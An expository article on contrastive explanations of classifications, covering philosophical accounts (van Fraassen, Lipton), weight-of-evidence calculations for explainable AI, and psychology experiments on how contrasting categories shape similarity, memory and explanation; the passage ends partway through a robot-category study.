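# Contrastive explanations of classifications and structure-mapping theory

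## Contrastive questions about class membership

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" by citing a difference between P and Q. Philosophers of science developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for events such as illnesses and famines. Psychologists adopted it soon afterwards, and since the late 2010s researchers in artificial intelligence have used it to explain why a program put an object into one class rather than another.

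Suppose a visitor asks a dog owner, "Why is that a beagle?" If the visitor was thinking of a foxhound, the owner can point to the dog's height, since a beagle stands at most about 15 inches at the shoulder and a foxhound around two feet. If the visitor was thinking of a basset hound, which is as short as a beagle, the owner has to point to the legs instead, which are very short for the body in a basset but not in a beagle. The owner can't answer either version of the question by pointing to the drooping ears, because all three breeds have them.

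A class is a set of objects that share a label, and a classifier is anything that assigns objects to classes, such as a vet, the key in a field guide, or a neural network. An attribute is a property of a single object, such as being striped. A relation holds between two or more objects, as when one block supports another. The fact is the class that the classifier assigned, and the foil is the class that the questioner contrasts with it. When the question compares two objects, the fact is the object that belongs to the class, and the foil is the other object.

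### One object or two

The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguishes alternative from congruent contrastive questions. An alternative question, such as "Why is this a beagle rather than a foxhound?", concerns one object and two mutually exclusive classes. A congruent question, such as "Why is this an arch and that not?", concerns two objects and one class to which both could have belonged. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also reports a similar division by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. They separate contrasts between two properties of one object from contrasts between two objects, and add a third type for one object at two times.

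The two forms differ in more than wording. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that a question about two independent cases combines two explanations. The cases have the same possible outcomes but different actual outcomes, and one generalisation accounts for both. To explain why one structure is an arch and another is not, a person applies the rule for arches twice, because the uprights in the first structure hold up a third block and those in the second hold up nothing. To answer an alternative question, such as why a dog is a beagle rather than a foxhound, a person applies a rule only once, to the fact that the dog is under 15 inches tall.

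### From the contrast class to the difference condition

The best-known early statement of the idea is in *The Scientific Image* by van Fraassen (1980), who credits unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. "Because he was hungry" answers only the first question. Van Fraassen therefore gave why-questions the form "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that the context usually supplies. His medical example is paresis, which strikes only some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among his brothers, has paresis, his untreated syphilis is an answer. The question has no answer if she is comparing him with the members of his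 country club, all of whom have had untreated syphilis.

Alan Garfinkel made the same point in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) retells. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other establishments, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all. Germund Hesslow, also writing in the 1980s, built the comparison into his definition of what needs explaining: an object, a property that the object has, and a reference class of objects that lack the property. An explanation accounts for the difference between the object and the reference class, so it leaves out whatever they have in common. Hilton (1991) illustrates this with the decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The war between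 the United States and Japan was a necessary condition of that decision, but it was equally present in the imagined case where the bomb was not dropped, so it does not explain the difference.

An answer also has to favour P over the other members of X, and van Fraassen found it hard to define favouring. Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. Vitamin C passes this test as an explanation of someone's recovery from a cold, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers, even if it has no effect on colds. A falling barometer also passes as an explanation of a storm. The same problem arises with class membership. A beagle club's tag on the collar makes "beagle" far more probable than "foxhound", yet the tag is not why the dog is a beagle. It may well be why an image classifier output "beagle", if the classifier learned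 in training to rely on such tags. An attribute can therefore explain a classifier's output without explaining why the object belongs to the class, or the reverse.

Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) bases its account on causes instead of probability. Under its difference condition, the answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name a cause of P for which the history of not-Q contains no corresponding event. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not if he did. The condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which infers a cause by comparing two cases that share every possible cause except one.

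David Lewis gave a rival account that does not use the notion of correspondence. In *Causal Explanation*, he separated plain why-questions from contrastive ones and held that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must give a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. His example was his own visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash meets this condition, but his wish to be among friends does not, because he had friends in Oxford too. Lipton objected in *Making a Difference* that the Monash invitation would still meet the condition if Oxford had also invited Lewis, even though it would not then explain his choice.

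The difference condition handles that case only if one already knows which absence to look for. Lewis had no invitation from Cambridge either, but that is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton admitted that the condition does not define "corresponding". He thought people can usually see which event is relevant in practice, but he wanted a principled analysis and did not have one. Structural alignment, a theory of how people match two descriptions part by part, may supply one.

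Lipton left another gap that matters for classes. His condition is easy to apply when there are two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones. But if the question is why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer, and no second history from which a cause could be missing. Congruent questions about classes involve two actual cases, but an alternative question, such as why this dog is a beagle rather than a foxhound, involves only one. To answer it, someone has to compare the beagle with a substitute, perhaps a typical foxhound or a list of foxhound attributes, and the answer may depend on which they use.

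### Does "rather than" mean "and not"?

In 1988 the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means no more than "why P and not Q?". On this reading the questioner wants two ordinary explanations, one of P and one of not-Q. If P and Q exclude each other, little further explanation is needed for not-Q, because P's happening ruled Q out. Lipton replied that if this were right, whatever explains why P rather than one incompatible foil would also explain why P rather than any other. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, if Johnson runs especially well at altitude and Christie does not. But if Williams runs equally well at altitude, it can't explain why the winner was Johnson and not Williams. Similarly, a dog's size may explain why it is a beagle rather than a foxhound, but not why it is a beagle rather than a basset.

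Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. John Carroll, who shared Temple's view, answered that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept and imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his own hand. When asked why, the man says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. His answer may explain why he uses a knife rather than a fire, but it hardly explains why he sticks a knife into his hand.

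Christopher Hitchcock's 1999 account can be used to defend Temple's side. Hitchcock counts a factor, a, as relevant to p when it changes the probability of p given background knowledge b, that is, when Pr(p | a, b) ≠ Pr(p | b). To explain "p rather than q" is to explain p in this sense after adding "p or q" to b. The questioner grants that the dog is either a beagle or a foxhound, so the owner need not rule out bassets or cats. But this defense gives up the claim that there are two explanations. As Gijsbers pointed out in a 2011 thesis, once both parties take "p or q" for granted and the two exclude each other, explaining p already explains not-q.

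The same thesis implies that making the fact less specific or the foil more specific never makes a contrastive question harder. If P′ entails P and Q entails Q′, then explaining P rather than Q is no harder than explaining P′ rather than Q′. Being a foxhound entails not being a beagle, so "why a beagle rather than a foxhound?" cannot be harder than "why a beagle rather than anything else?". Being a beagle entails being a dog, so "why a dog rather than a cat?" cannot be harder than "why a beagle rather than a cat?". Lipton had claimed that explaining a contrast is sometimes harder than explaining the fact alone. For example, Kate's good essay might explain why she won a prize without explaining why she won it rather than Frank, who also wrote a good essay. Gijsbers answers that if Frank's essay was also good, "she wrote a good essay" did not explain Kate's win either.

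Temple's reading fits congruent questions better, since on Gijsbers's analysis these do call for two explanations. Lipton rejected it even for these. He took Jones to be a stand-in for how Smith's past would have differed had Smith stayed healthy, which nobody can observe. Comparing Smith with Jones holds fixed everything the two men share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. If that is right, the choice of comparison object matters a good deal, because comparing an arch with a structure that is almost an arch holds far more fixed than comparing it with a heap of sand.

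### Whether every explanation is contrastive

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel suggested that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (Ylikoski, 2001) starts its theory of causal explanation from a contrastive question. Opponents describe someone who sees a green flame and wants to know why it is there, with no other colour or object in mind. A contrastivist can always add "rather than not" to the question, but David-Hillel Ruben dismisses this as a "tedious pleonasm", since it doesn't narrow the question.

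Gijsbers proposes to settle the dispute by treating a contrastive explanation as a fragment of the full answer to a plain question. The full answer would include every factor that made a difference between the fact and any alternative to it. Nobody ever gives the full answer for an event, because it would include the event's whole causal history. He concludes that the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "explanation".

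Contrasts are easier to list in classification than in history. A classifier with a fixed list of classes has finitely many foils and works from finitely many inputs, so someone could in principle write out all the contrasts. With a thousand classes, that would mean 999 comparisons for a single object, so there is a practical reason to name one foil whichever side is right about the philosophy.

### How the idea reached artificial intelligence

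Miller's review, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2019, brought this literature to computer scientists. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and he surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences to give them something better. The first of his main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q. His running example is an imaginary program that sorts images of arthropods using a deliberately simple model:

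| Class | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

In the table, a spider and a bee differ in all five attributes, while a beetle and a fly differ only in the number of eyes. In Miller's sample dialogue, a user asks why the program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program cites the eight legs. It could also have cited the eyes or wings, but one difference is enough. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods. Its list of classes limits the foils that a user can sensibly raise. The table also fills the gap that Lipton left for alternative questions, because the row for beetles stands in for the beetle that the animal might have been.

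Miller complained that most existing systems accepted contrastive questions but did not give contrastive answers. A program that returns one complete explanation for P and another for Q leaves the user to find the difference. Stating only the difference is often less work, since the program need not give every cause of its decision. But people often ask only "why P?", so the program must either ask for the foil or infer it. Miller overstates the evidence when he writes that people request only contrastive explanations. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, reject the idea that every plain question has an implicit foil. They think people typically ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened.

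In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew on Miller's review to design a text classifier that highlights words in its input as evidence for its decision. They made the highlights contrastive, to their knowledge for the first time in language processing. Their classifier predicts a class first and then selects the words. In the earlier systems they criticise, a program selected the words first and predicted the class from those alone. The selection step could therefore determine the class itself and encode it in a way readers would not think to check, such as the position of the highlighted words.

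## Why the useful attributes change with the contrasting class

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, use zebras, horses and tigers to show how an explanation depends on its foil, the class being contrasted. Zebras have stripes and eat plants. Horses also eat plants, and tigers also have stripes. If someone asks why a program classified an animal as a zebra rather than a horse, the answer is its stripes. If the foil is a tiger, the answer is that the animal eats plants.

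Their program represents attributes and classes as nodes in a network, where an attribute can support a class or count against it. Every node starts with a score of 0.5. Both attributes support "zebra", which ends up with 0.875. "Horse" and "tiger" each have one attribute for them and one against, and stay at 0.5. The zebra leads by the same amount in both comparisons, so the scores alone don't show that the two questions have different answers. To find the answers, Yin and colleagues subtract each attribute's influence on the foil from its influence on the fact.

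### Weights against a named foil

With probabilities, one can calculate how much each attribute contributes against each foil. An attribute's weight in favour of the fact, as against the foil, is

weight = ln [P(attribute | fact) / P(attribute | foil)]

Here P(attribute | fact) is the proportion of the fact's members that have the attribute, and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive weight favours the fact, a negative weight favours the foil, and an attribute equally common in both has a weight of zero. The sign follows what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood. Under this law, as given in the encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of*, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable given the first than given the second.

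Statisticians call this quantity the weight of evidence. Alan Turing used the ratio inside the brackets for code-breaking in 1941, according to *Weight of Evidence*, a 1985 survey by his wartime colleague I. J. Good. To derive the logarithm, Good assumes that the weight depends only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and that the final probability depends only on the weight and the initial probability. These assumptions imply that the weight is a function of the ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, the function has to be a logarithm.

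The following figures are illustrative, not measurements:

| Attribute | Zebra | Horse | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has stripes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Eats plants | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Against a horse, stripes have a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, and eating plants has a weight of ln(0.99/0.99) = 0. Against a tiger, stripes have a weight of only ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.01, and eating plants has a weight of 4.60. An attribute that the foil shares with the fact gets a weight near zero, even if it is very typical of the fact.

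Suppose that the attributes are independent within each class, so that learning that a zebra has stripes tells you nothing more about its diet. The probability of both attributes is then the product of their separate probabilities, and Bayes's rule gives

ln [P(fact | attributes) / P(foil | attributes)] = ln [P(fact) / P(foil)] + sum of the weights

If the fact and the foil were equally probable beforehand, the first term on the right is zero, and the weights sum to the log odds. For zebra against horse, the sum is 4.60, or odds of 99 to 1. For zebra against tiger, it is 4.61, or 100 to 1. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023), which explains how a program infers someone's goal from their actions, assumes equal initial probabilities, so it can define the weight directly as the log of the final odds.

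Unequal initial probabilities can change the conclusion without changing the weights. If horses outnumber zebras 100 to 1 where the animal was seen, the first term is −4.61, and the total against a horse is −0.01. The animal is then about as likely to be a horse as a zebra, even though its stripes are as strong evidence for "zebra" as before. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) recommend showing users the initial odds and the weights separately, because people tend to neglect initial probabilities when they interpret final ones.

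Good treats the weight against a named rival as an ordinary weight calculated on the assumption that one of the two hypotheses is true. Hitchcock does much the same for contrastive questions when he adds "p or q" to the background knowledge. Weights against different foils can also be added. The weight of stripes for zebra against tiger is their weight for zebra against horse plus their weight for horse against tiger, or 4.595 − 4.585 = 0.010. For each attribute, a program with a thousand classes can therefore store one log probability per class and subtract, instead of storing a separate weight for each of the 499,500 pairs.

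### Leaving the foil out

People often ask "Why is it a zebra?" without naming a contrasting class, but the formula still needs one for its denominator. A common choice is everything that is not a zebra. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses this class to simplify its calculations, although its method works with any foil. The proportion of non-zebras that have stripes is an average over the other classes, so it depends on how common each of those classes is.

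Suppose that 90% of the non-zebras are horses and 10% are tigers. The proportion with stripes is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.107, so stripes have a weight of ln(0.99/0.107) = 2.22. The proportion that eat plants is 0.892, which gives a weight of 0.10. If 90% are tigers instead, the two attributes almost exactly trade places:

| Foil | Weight of stripes | Weight of eating plants |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4.60 | 0.00 |
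| Tiger | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 90% horses, 10% tigers | 2.22 | 0.10 |
| 10% horses, 90% tigers | 0.11 | 2.22 |

The zebra is the same in the last two rows. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that when there are many attributes, a program could display only those with weights beyond a threshold, and they cite Good's rule of thumb, a threshold of 2. A user would then see only "stripes" in the third row and only "eats plants" in the fourth. Someone who added a few thousand tiger photographs to the collection could therefore change the explanation of an old zebra photograph from "stripes" to "eats plants", and the user could not tell why.

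The mix of alternatives can even determine whether an attribute counts for or against the fact. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis over a group of alternatives depends on the alternatives' relative probabilities. One reader illustrated this with a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed. A toss that lands heads is evidence against "fair" if the only alternative is a two-headed coin, but proves the coin is fair if the only alternative is a two-tailed one. When both alternatives are possible, heads favours "fair" only if the two-tailed coin is more probable than the two-headed one.

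In Lipton's philosophical version of the problem, asking why an event happened rather than not means asking what would have been different beforehand if it hadn't happened. Johnson could lose a race in so many ways that this question has no definite answer, but it becomes much more definite if we stipulate that he lost to Christie. "Not a zebra" similarly leaves open what the animal would have been instead. The calculation fills this in using the proportions of horses and tigers, which may not match what the questioner had in mind.

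Another approach is to answer for every possible foil and combine the answers. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does this for programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. If the user names no foil, the explanation omits only the factors that are irrelevant to every valid foil. For the zebra, this gives both stripes and eating plants, whatever the proportions of horses and tigers. But with hundreds of classes, nearly every attribute separates the animal from some other class, so the answer may become a full description of the animal.

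Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead rule out the other classes in stages, because they doubt that a doctor would learn much from comparing one disease with a hundred thousand others. Their example first explains why a patient's illness is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. Applied to the three animals, the method could first explain why the animal is a zebra or a horse rather than a tiger, and then why it is a zebra rather than a horse. Eating plants has a weight of 4.60 in the first stage, and stripes have the same weight in the second. In the first stage, stripes count in favour of the tiger. If zebras and horses are equally common, only half of that group has stripes, so the weight is ln(0.50/0.98) = −0.67. A single score for "zebra" would not show that the effect of stripes changes between stages.

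In neural networks that classify photographs, the visual concepts that matter can also depend on the contrasting class. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) scored visual concepts by their effect on the choice between two classes, and found behaviour specific to particular pairs, which scores for a single class did not capture.

### Why weights against a mixture don't add up

When 90% of the non-zebras are horses, the separate weights of the two attributes sum to 2.33, or odds of about 10 to 1. But 98.01% of zebras have both attributes and only 0.989% of non-zebras do, so their correct combined weight is ln(0.9801/0.00989) = 4.60, or odds of 99 to 1.

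The sum falls short because the attributes are independent within each class but not among non-zebras as a whole. About 92% of the striped non-zebras are tigers, which hardly ever eat plants. Stripes rule out most of the horses, and eating plants then rules out most of the tigers. Each attribute looks weak on its own because stripes rule out almost no tigers and eating plants rules out almost no horses.

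This problem caused a dispute among designers of expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by specialists. In 1976, Duda, Hart and Nilsson proposed updating the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence. They assumed the evidence was independent both when the hypothesis was true and when it was false. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved that this assumption is too strong when three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses cover all the possibilities. If it holds for all of them, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

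Johnson shows why the second half of the assumption usually fails by imagining two instruments that measure the same quantity with independent errors. Given the true value, the readings are independent. But if all we know is that the true value is not 5, the readings are likely to be close to each other, so one helps predict the other. Likewise, "not a zebra" covers several kinds of animal, and one attribute helps predict another by indicating which kind the animal is.

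*Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, a section of E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability theory, points out that one can always pick two of the hypotheses and compare only those, which makes the weights additive again. Naming a single foil therefore simplifies the arithmetic and clarifies the question.

The total against a mixture is also correct if each attribute is weighed given those already considered, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do. But each attribute's share then depends on the order. If stripes come first, they get 2.22 and eating plants gets 2.37. If eating plants comes first, it gets 0.10 and stripes get 4.49. Both pairs sum to 4.60, apart from rounding. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* describes another remedy, which its author adopted after getting poor results from a program for explaining probabilistic networks. The program now combines the alternatives only after taking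 all the evidence into account. This gives the right total but doesn't divide it among the attributes.

### Attributes that define the class

One might object that the attributes that define a class explain membership whatever the contrasting class is. A figure is a square because it has four equal sides and four right angles, and that seems true regardless of what else it might have been.

Usually only part of a definition answers a particular question, so reciting the whole definition includes the right answer without identifying it. Equal sides explain why a figure is a square rather than an oblong, and right angles explain why it is a square rather than a rhombus without right angles. Having four sides is also part of the definition, but it explains neither contrast, though it would explain why the figure is a square rather than a triangle.

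Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of conditions sufficient for the smoke would include many that the engine also needs in order to run. Removing one of those might stop the smoke only by preventing the car from starting. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally omits these shared conditions, which makes it much more useful for repairs.

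The objection does succeed when a single attribute defines the class and every foil lacks it. An atom is gold because it has 79 protons, which equally explains why it is gold rather than silver, platinum or copper. But a defining attribute can be a poor answer if it nearly restates the question. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* considers why Donald Trump rather than Hillary Clinton became president of the United States in 2016. Winning a majority of the electoral votes may explain why Trump became president, but Shan argues that it doesn't satisfy someone who asks the contrastive question, because that person wants to know why Trump rather than Clinton won the majority.

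The square and the gold atom also show that discriminating between two classes is different from being the reason for membership in one. Having four sides is part of the reason a figure is a square, but it doesn't discriminate between a square and a rhombus. A yellow colour discriminates very well between gold and silver, but it is not the reason a spoon is gold, since a gilded silver spoon is just as yellow. The log-ratio formula measures only how well an attribute discriminates, so it can give colour a very large weight. Lipton's difference condition also requires the difference to be a cause of the fact.

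The purpose of a choice can also rule out a difference as an explanation. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) discusses a person with a bag of peanuts and raisins who wants the sweeter snack and eats the raisins. Raisins and peanuts also differ in size, but only the difference in taste explains the choice.

A zebra's stripes, like the tag on the beagle's collar, are good evidence of its class and may be why a program classified the animal as a zebra. But they do not make it a zebra, since a foal born to two zebras would be a zebra even without stripes.

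To explain a program's decision, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate how common each attribute is among the objects the program assigns to a class, rather than among the class's true members. If the program labels every striped animal a zebra, the weights will reflect that mistake, but they still don't show which attributes the program used. Zebras have stiff, upright manes, while a horse's mane usually falls to one side. A program that responded only to stripes would still label most animals with upright manes zebras, so an upright mane would get a large weight against "horse". To find out whether the program uses the mane, someone would have to alter it in the photograph and see whether the label changes.

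### When the foil makes no difference

If there are only two classes, the fact determines the foil. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, where a program classifies breast tissue as malignant or benign. They sorted the 30 measurements of each sample into ten attributes. For one sample, the initial odds, the radius and the area all counted slightly against "malignant", but concavity and compactness counted so strongly in favour that the program chose it anyway. "Why malignant?" and "why malignant rather than benign?" have the same answer here, because "not malignant" and "benign" are the same class. The problem that Johnson identified doesn't arise either, because "everything else" is just the other class, so attributes that are independent within each class are independent within "everything else" too.

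When there are three classes, asking what would remove a classification is different from asking what would change it to a particular other class. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) considers a patient whose test results lead a program to diagnose type 2 of a disease, where the possible types are 0, 1 and 2. A change in the results that removes this diagnosis might lead to type 1, so it doesn't necessarily show what would have led to type 0.

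A program with only two labels can still be contrasting one class with a mixture of others. If it sorts photographs into "zebra" and "not a zebra", the second class contains both horses and tigers, and the program's weights depend on the proportion of each, just as they would if it had three labels.

With more than two classes, the choice of foil still does not affect the usefulness of an attribute that is equally common in all the other classes. The attribute is just as common in any mixture of those classes, whatever the share of each. In Miller's table of arthropods, the beetle, the bee and the fly all have six legs, so the spider's eight legs distinguish it equally well from each of them and from any mixture of the three. Its lack of a stinger, however, distinguishes it only from the bee.

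## How the contrasting class shapes what people notice and explain

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed that the alternatives also affect how much weight people give a feature when they judge how alike two things are. In his theory, the similarity of objects a and b rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has. If the order of the two objects doesn't matter, the formula is

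similarity = θ × f(features of both) − f(features of a only) − f(features of b only)

Here f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ sets how heavily the shared features count. A feature can stand out because it is intense, like a loud tone, or because it is useful for sorting the objects at hand, which Tversky called its diagnostic value. The feature "real" has no diagnostic value in a set of actual animals, since they all have it, just as an attribute equally common in fact and foil has a log-ratio weight of zero. If a centaur and a mermaid are added, "real" becomes a good way to divide the set. By Tversky's diagnosticity principle, the actual animals should then seem more alike.

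Tversky tested the principle with drawings of faces. Fifty people saw a neutral face above a frowning face and two smiling ones, and picked the face most similar to the neutral one. The frowning face got 44% of the choices, and one of the smiling faces got 42%. For another fifty people, he replaced the other smiling face with a second frowning face. The original frowning face then got 12%, and the remaining smiling face got 80%.

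A larger experiment used 20 sets of countries, with 35 people in each of two groups. In one set, people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Hungary and a third country, which was Poland for one group and Norway for the other:

| Third country | Sweden | Hungary | Third country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Separate groups of 25 people had sorted the same countries into pairs. When the set included Poland, 60% paired Austria with Sweden, and when it included Norway, 96% paired Austria with Hungary. Similarity judgments seemed to depend on how people grouped the countries. But Austria is an extreme case, and the average shift across all 20 sets was only 9 percentage points.

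### Did the similarity really change?

Another possible explanation for these choices is what Medin and colleagues called substitution. Suppose some people always think Austria is most like a Nordic country. They all choose Sweden when it is the only Nordic option but split between Sweden and Norway when both are offered, so Sweden loses votes although nobody has changed their mind. In Tversky's figures, Sweden got 49% as the only Nordic option, and Sweden and Norway together got 40%, so most of Sweden's 35-point loss could be substitution. The drop that substitution cannot explain is larger for the faces, from 44% for the single frowning face to 20% for the two frowning faces together.

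*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) reports four replications with larger samples and plans published in advance. After choosing the most similar item, participants ranked all three. Substitution can't affect whether someone ranks Sweden above Hungary, so a shift in the rankings would be better evidence for Tversky's principle. The results below are in percentage points, and positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted. For the faces, the shift in choices is the average for the frowning and the smiling face.

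| Materials | Participants | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 254 Dutch students | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces | 202 American online workers | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries | 198 Dutch students | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries | 201 American online workers | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Evers and Lakens pooled the four studies and found a small effect on choices and no reliable effect on rankings. They could not explain why one study was an exception. The ranking result conflicts with Tversky's report that his result also held when people ranked the options. The replications are larger, and they give little reason to think that a new alternative changes how similar two things seem.

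The alternatives did greatly change how people sorted the items. In the Dutch study with faces, 82% of people who saw two smiling faces grouped them together, as did 78% of those who saw two frowning faces. Sorting is also closer to explaining than judging overall similarity is, since sorting and explaining both require a feature that separates the classes.

### Remembering a category by its rival

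A contrasting class can also distort what people remember about a category. In *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, Davis and Love (2008) taught 188 students four categories of rectangles. Each category combined a height (short or tall) with the position of a short vertical line on the base (left or right). All the students learned the same categories, but they chose from different sets of answers. Some only chose between two categories that differed in height, and others only between two that differed in line position. The rest either saw a mixture of these questions or chose among all four categories every time.

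Afterwards the students adjusted a rectangle on the screen until it looked like the average member of each category. The true averages of neighbouring categories were 6 mm apart. Students who had practised only one kind of contrast placed the average 1.7 mm too far from the rival category on the dimension that had separated the answers, and 0.7 mm too close on the other dimension. Students who had needed both dimensions exaggerated both by a little over 0.9 mm. Typicality ratings showed a similar pattern, with higher ratings for rectangles further from the rival category.

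Davis and Love explain the exaggeration with a learning rule that corrects errors. A learner stores the centre of each category, m. A new item x activates the category by an amount a, which is greater the closer x is to m. After the learner hears the right answer, the centre moves by

change in m = η × (t − a) × a × (x − m) / s²

where η is the learning rate, s is the spread of the category, and t is the activation that the item should have caused. If x belongs to the category, t is at least as large as a, and the centre moves towards x or stays put. If x belongs to the rival category, t is zero, so t − a is negative and the centre moves away from x. Suppose the centre of a tall category is at 21 mm and the learner sees a 17 mm rectangle that belongs to the short category. Then x − m is −4, the two negative terms multiply to a positive one, and the centre moves above 21 mm. Enough such corrections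 turn the stored category into a caricature. The rule predicts no shift on a dimension that doesn't separate the answers, so it does not account for the 0.7 mm error. That error fits an older finding that people remember sizes as closer to the overall average than they were.

In a 2010 article, *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options*, Davis and Love extended the result to everyday categories, such as energy sources that varied in cost and pollution, and political candidates' supporters, who varied in age and income. Changing the available answers again distorted what people remembered. Davis and Love suggest that political debate may distort the public's view of important issues in the same way.

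Levering, Mross and colleagues (2023), in *Contrast Categories Elicit Illusory Correlations When Learning Social Groups*, found a less obvious distortion, in which students remembered a group as more different from the contrasting group than it was. They asked 147 students to learn which of two dormitories each of 20 imaginary residents lived in, using scores from 0 to 10 for academic, athletic and social traits. Only one trait distinguished the dormitories. Every student saw the same residents for one dormitory, Mydro Hall, which averaged 5.00 on every trait. Students remembered Mydro's average on the distinguishing trait as 5.80 when the other dormitory scored lower on it, and as 4.27 when the other dormitory scored higher.

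Some students also misremembered a trait on which the two dormitories were equal. Students estimated Mydro's average social score at 4.11 when it was the more academic dormitory and at 6.92 when it was the less academic one. They seem to have inferred that studious people are less sociable, although the profiles they studied showed almost no relation between the two traits. A person who remembers Mydro this way might explain that someone lives there "because he isn't very sociable", and be wrong about both the resident and the dormitory.

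In *The role of contrast in category learning*, Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) tested whether people confuse two categories less after learning them in contrast with each other. They divided a circle of gradually changing shapes into four categories, A to D, so that A lay between B and D, opposite C. The 223 students learned made-up names for the categories by choosing which of two shapes a name belonged to. When the name was for category A, the wrong shape always came from B for some students and always from D for others.

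In a later test without feedback, students gave each shape one of the four names. When they were wrong, they chose the name of the right category's uncontrasted neighbour about 15 percentage points more often than that of its contrasted neighbour. This happened even though the contrasted category's shapes had appeared next to the right name throughout training, which might have led students to associate the two. Students were also better at choosing between shapes from contrasted categories than between shapes from uncontrasted neighbours. That advantage was greater for typical shapes than for shapes near a boundary, where contrast might be expected to help most. Familiarity may explain this, since training had used only typical shapes.

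As with Tversky's principle, the evidence that contrast affects similarity is weaker than the evidence that it affects how people tell classes apart. When trained students chose which shape was most similar to a target, they picked the contrasted neighbour and the uncontrasted one about equally often. Individual students mostly stuck to one or the other, depending largely on which pairs they had trained on. Results from a separate group of 91 untrained people showed that this was because the shapes did not look evenly spaced. After correcting for this, Altenhof and Lupyan conclude that contrast made categories seem less alike, but the uneven spacing had a larger effect than the training.

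### Explaining why a robot is a glorp

None of these experiments had participants explain anything. Williams and Lombrozo (2010) asked for explanations in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, using four robots from each of two invented alien categories, glorps and drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape classified 75% of the robots correctly. A less obvious feature, foot shape, classified all eight. Each robot's feet were shaped differently from the others', but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' feet were flat.

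In the first experiment, 150 people studied the robots one at a time, each with its label, while keeping a sheet that showed all eight. Half had to explain why each robot might be of its type, and half had to describe it. Both groups had 50 seconds per robot. Asked later what the difference between glorps and drents was, they answered as follows:

| Difference reported | Explained | Described |
|---|---|---|
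| Pointy or flat feet (100% rule) | 26 | 6 |
| Square or round body (75% rule) | 14 | 40 |
| Something else, or none | 35 | 29 |

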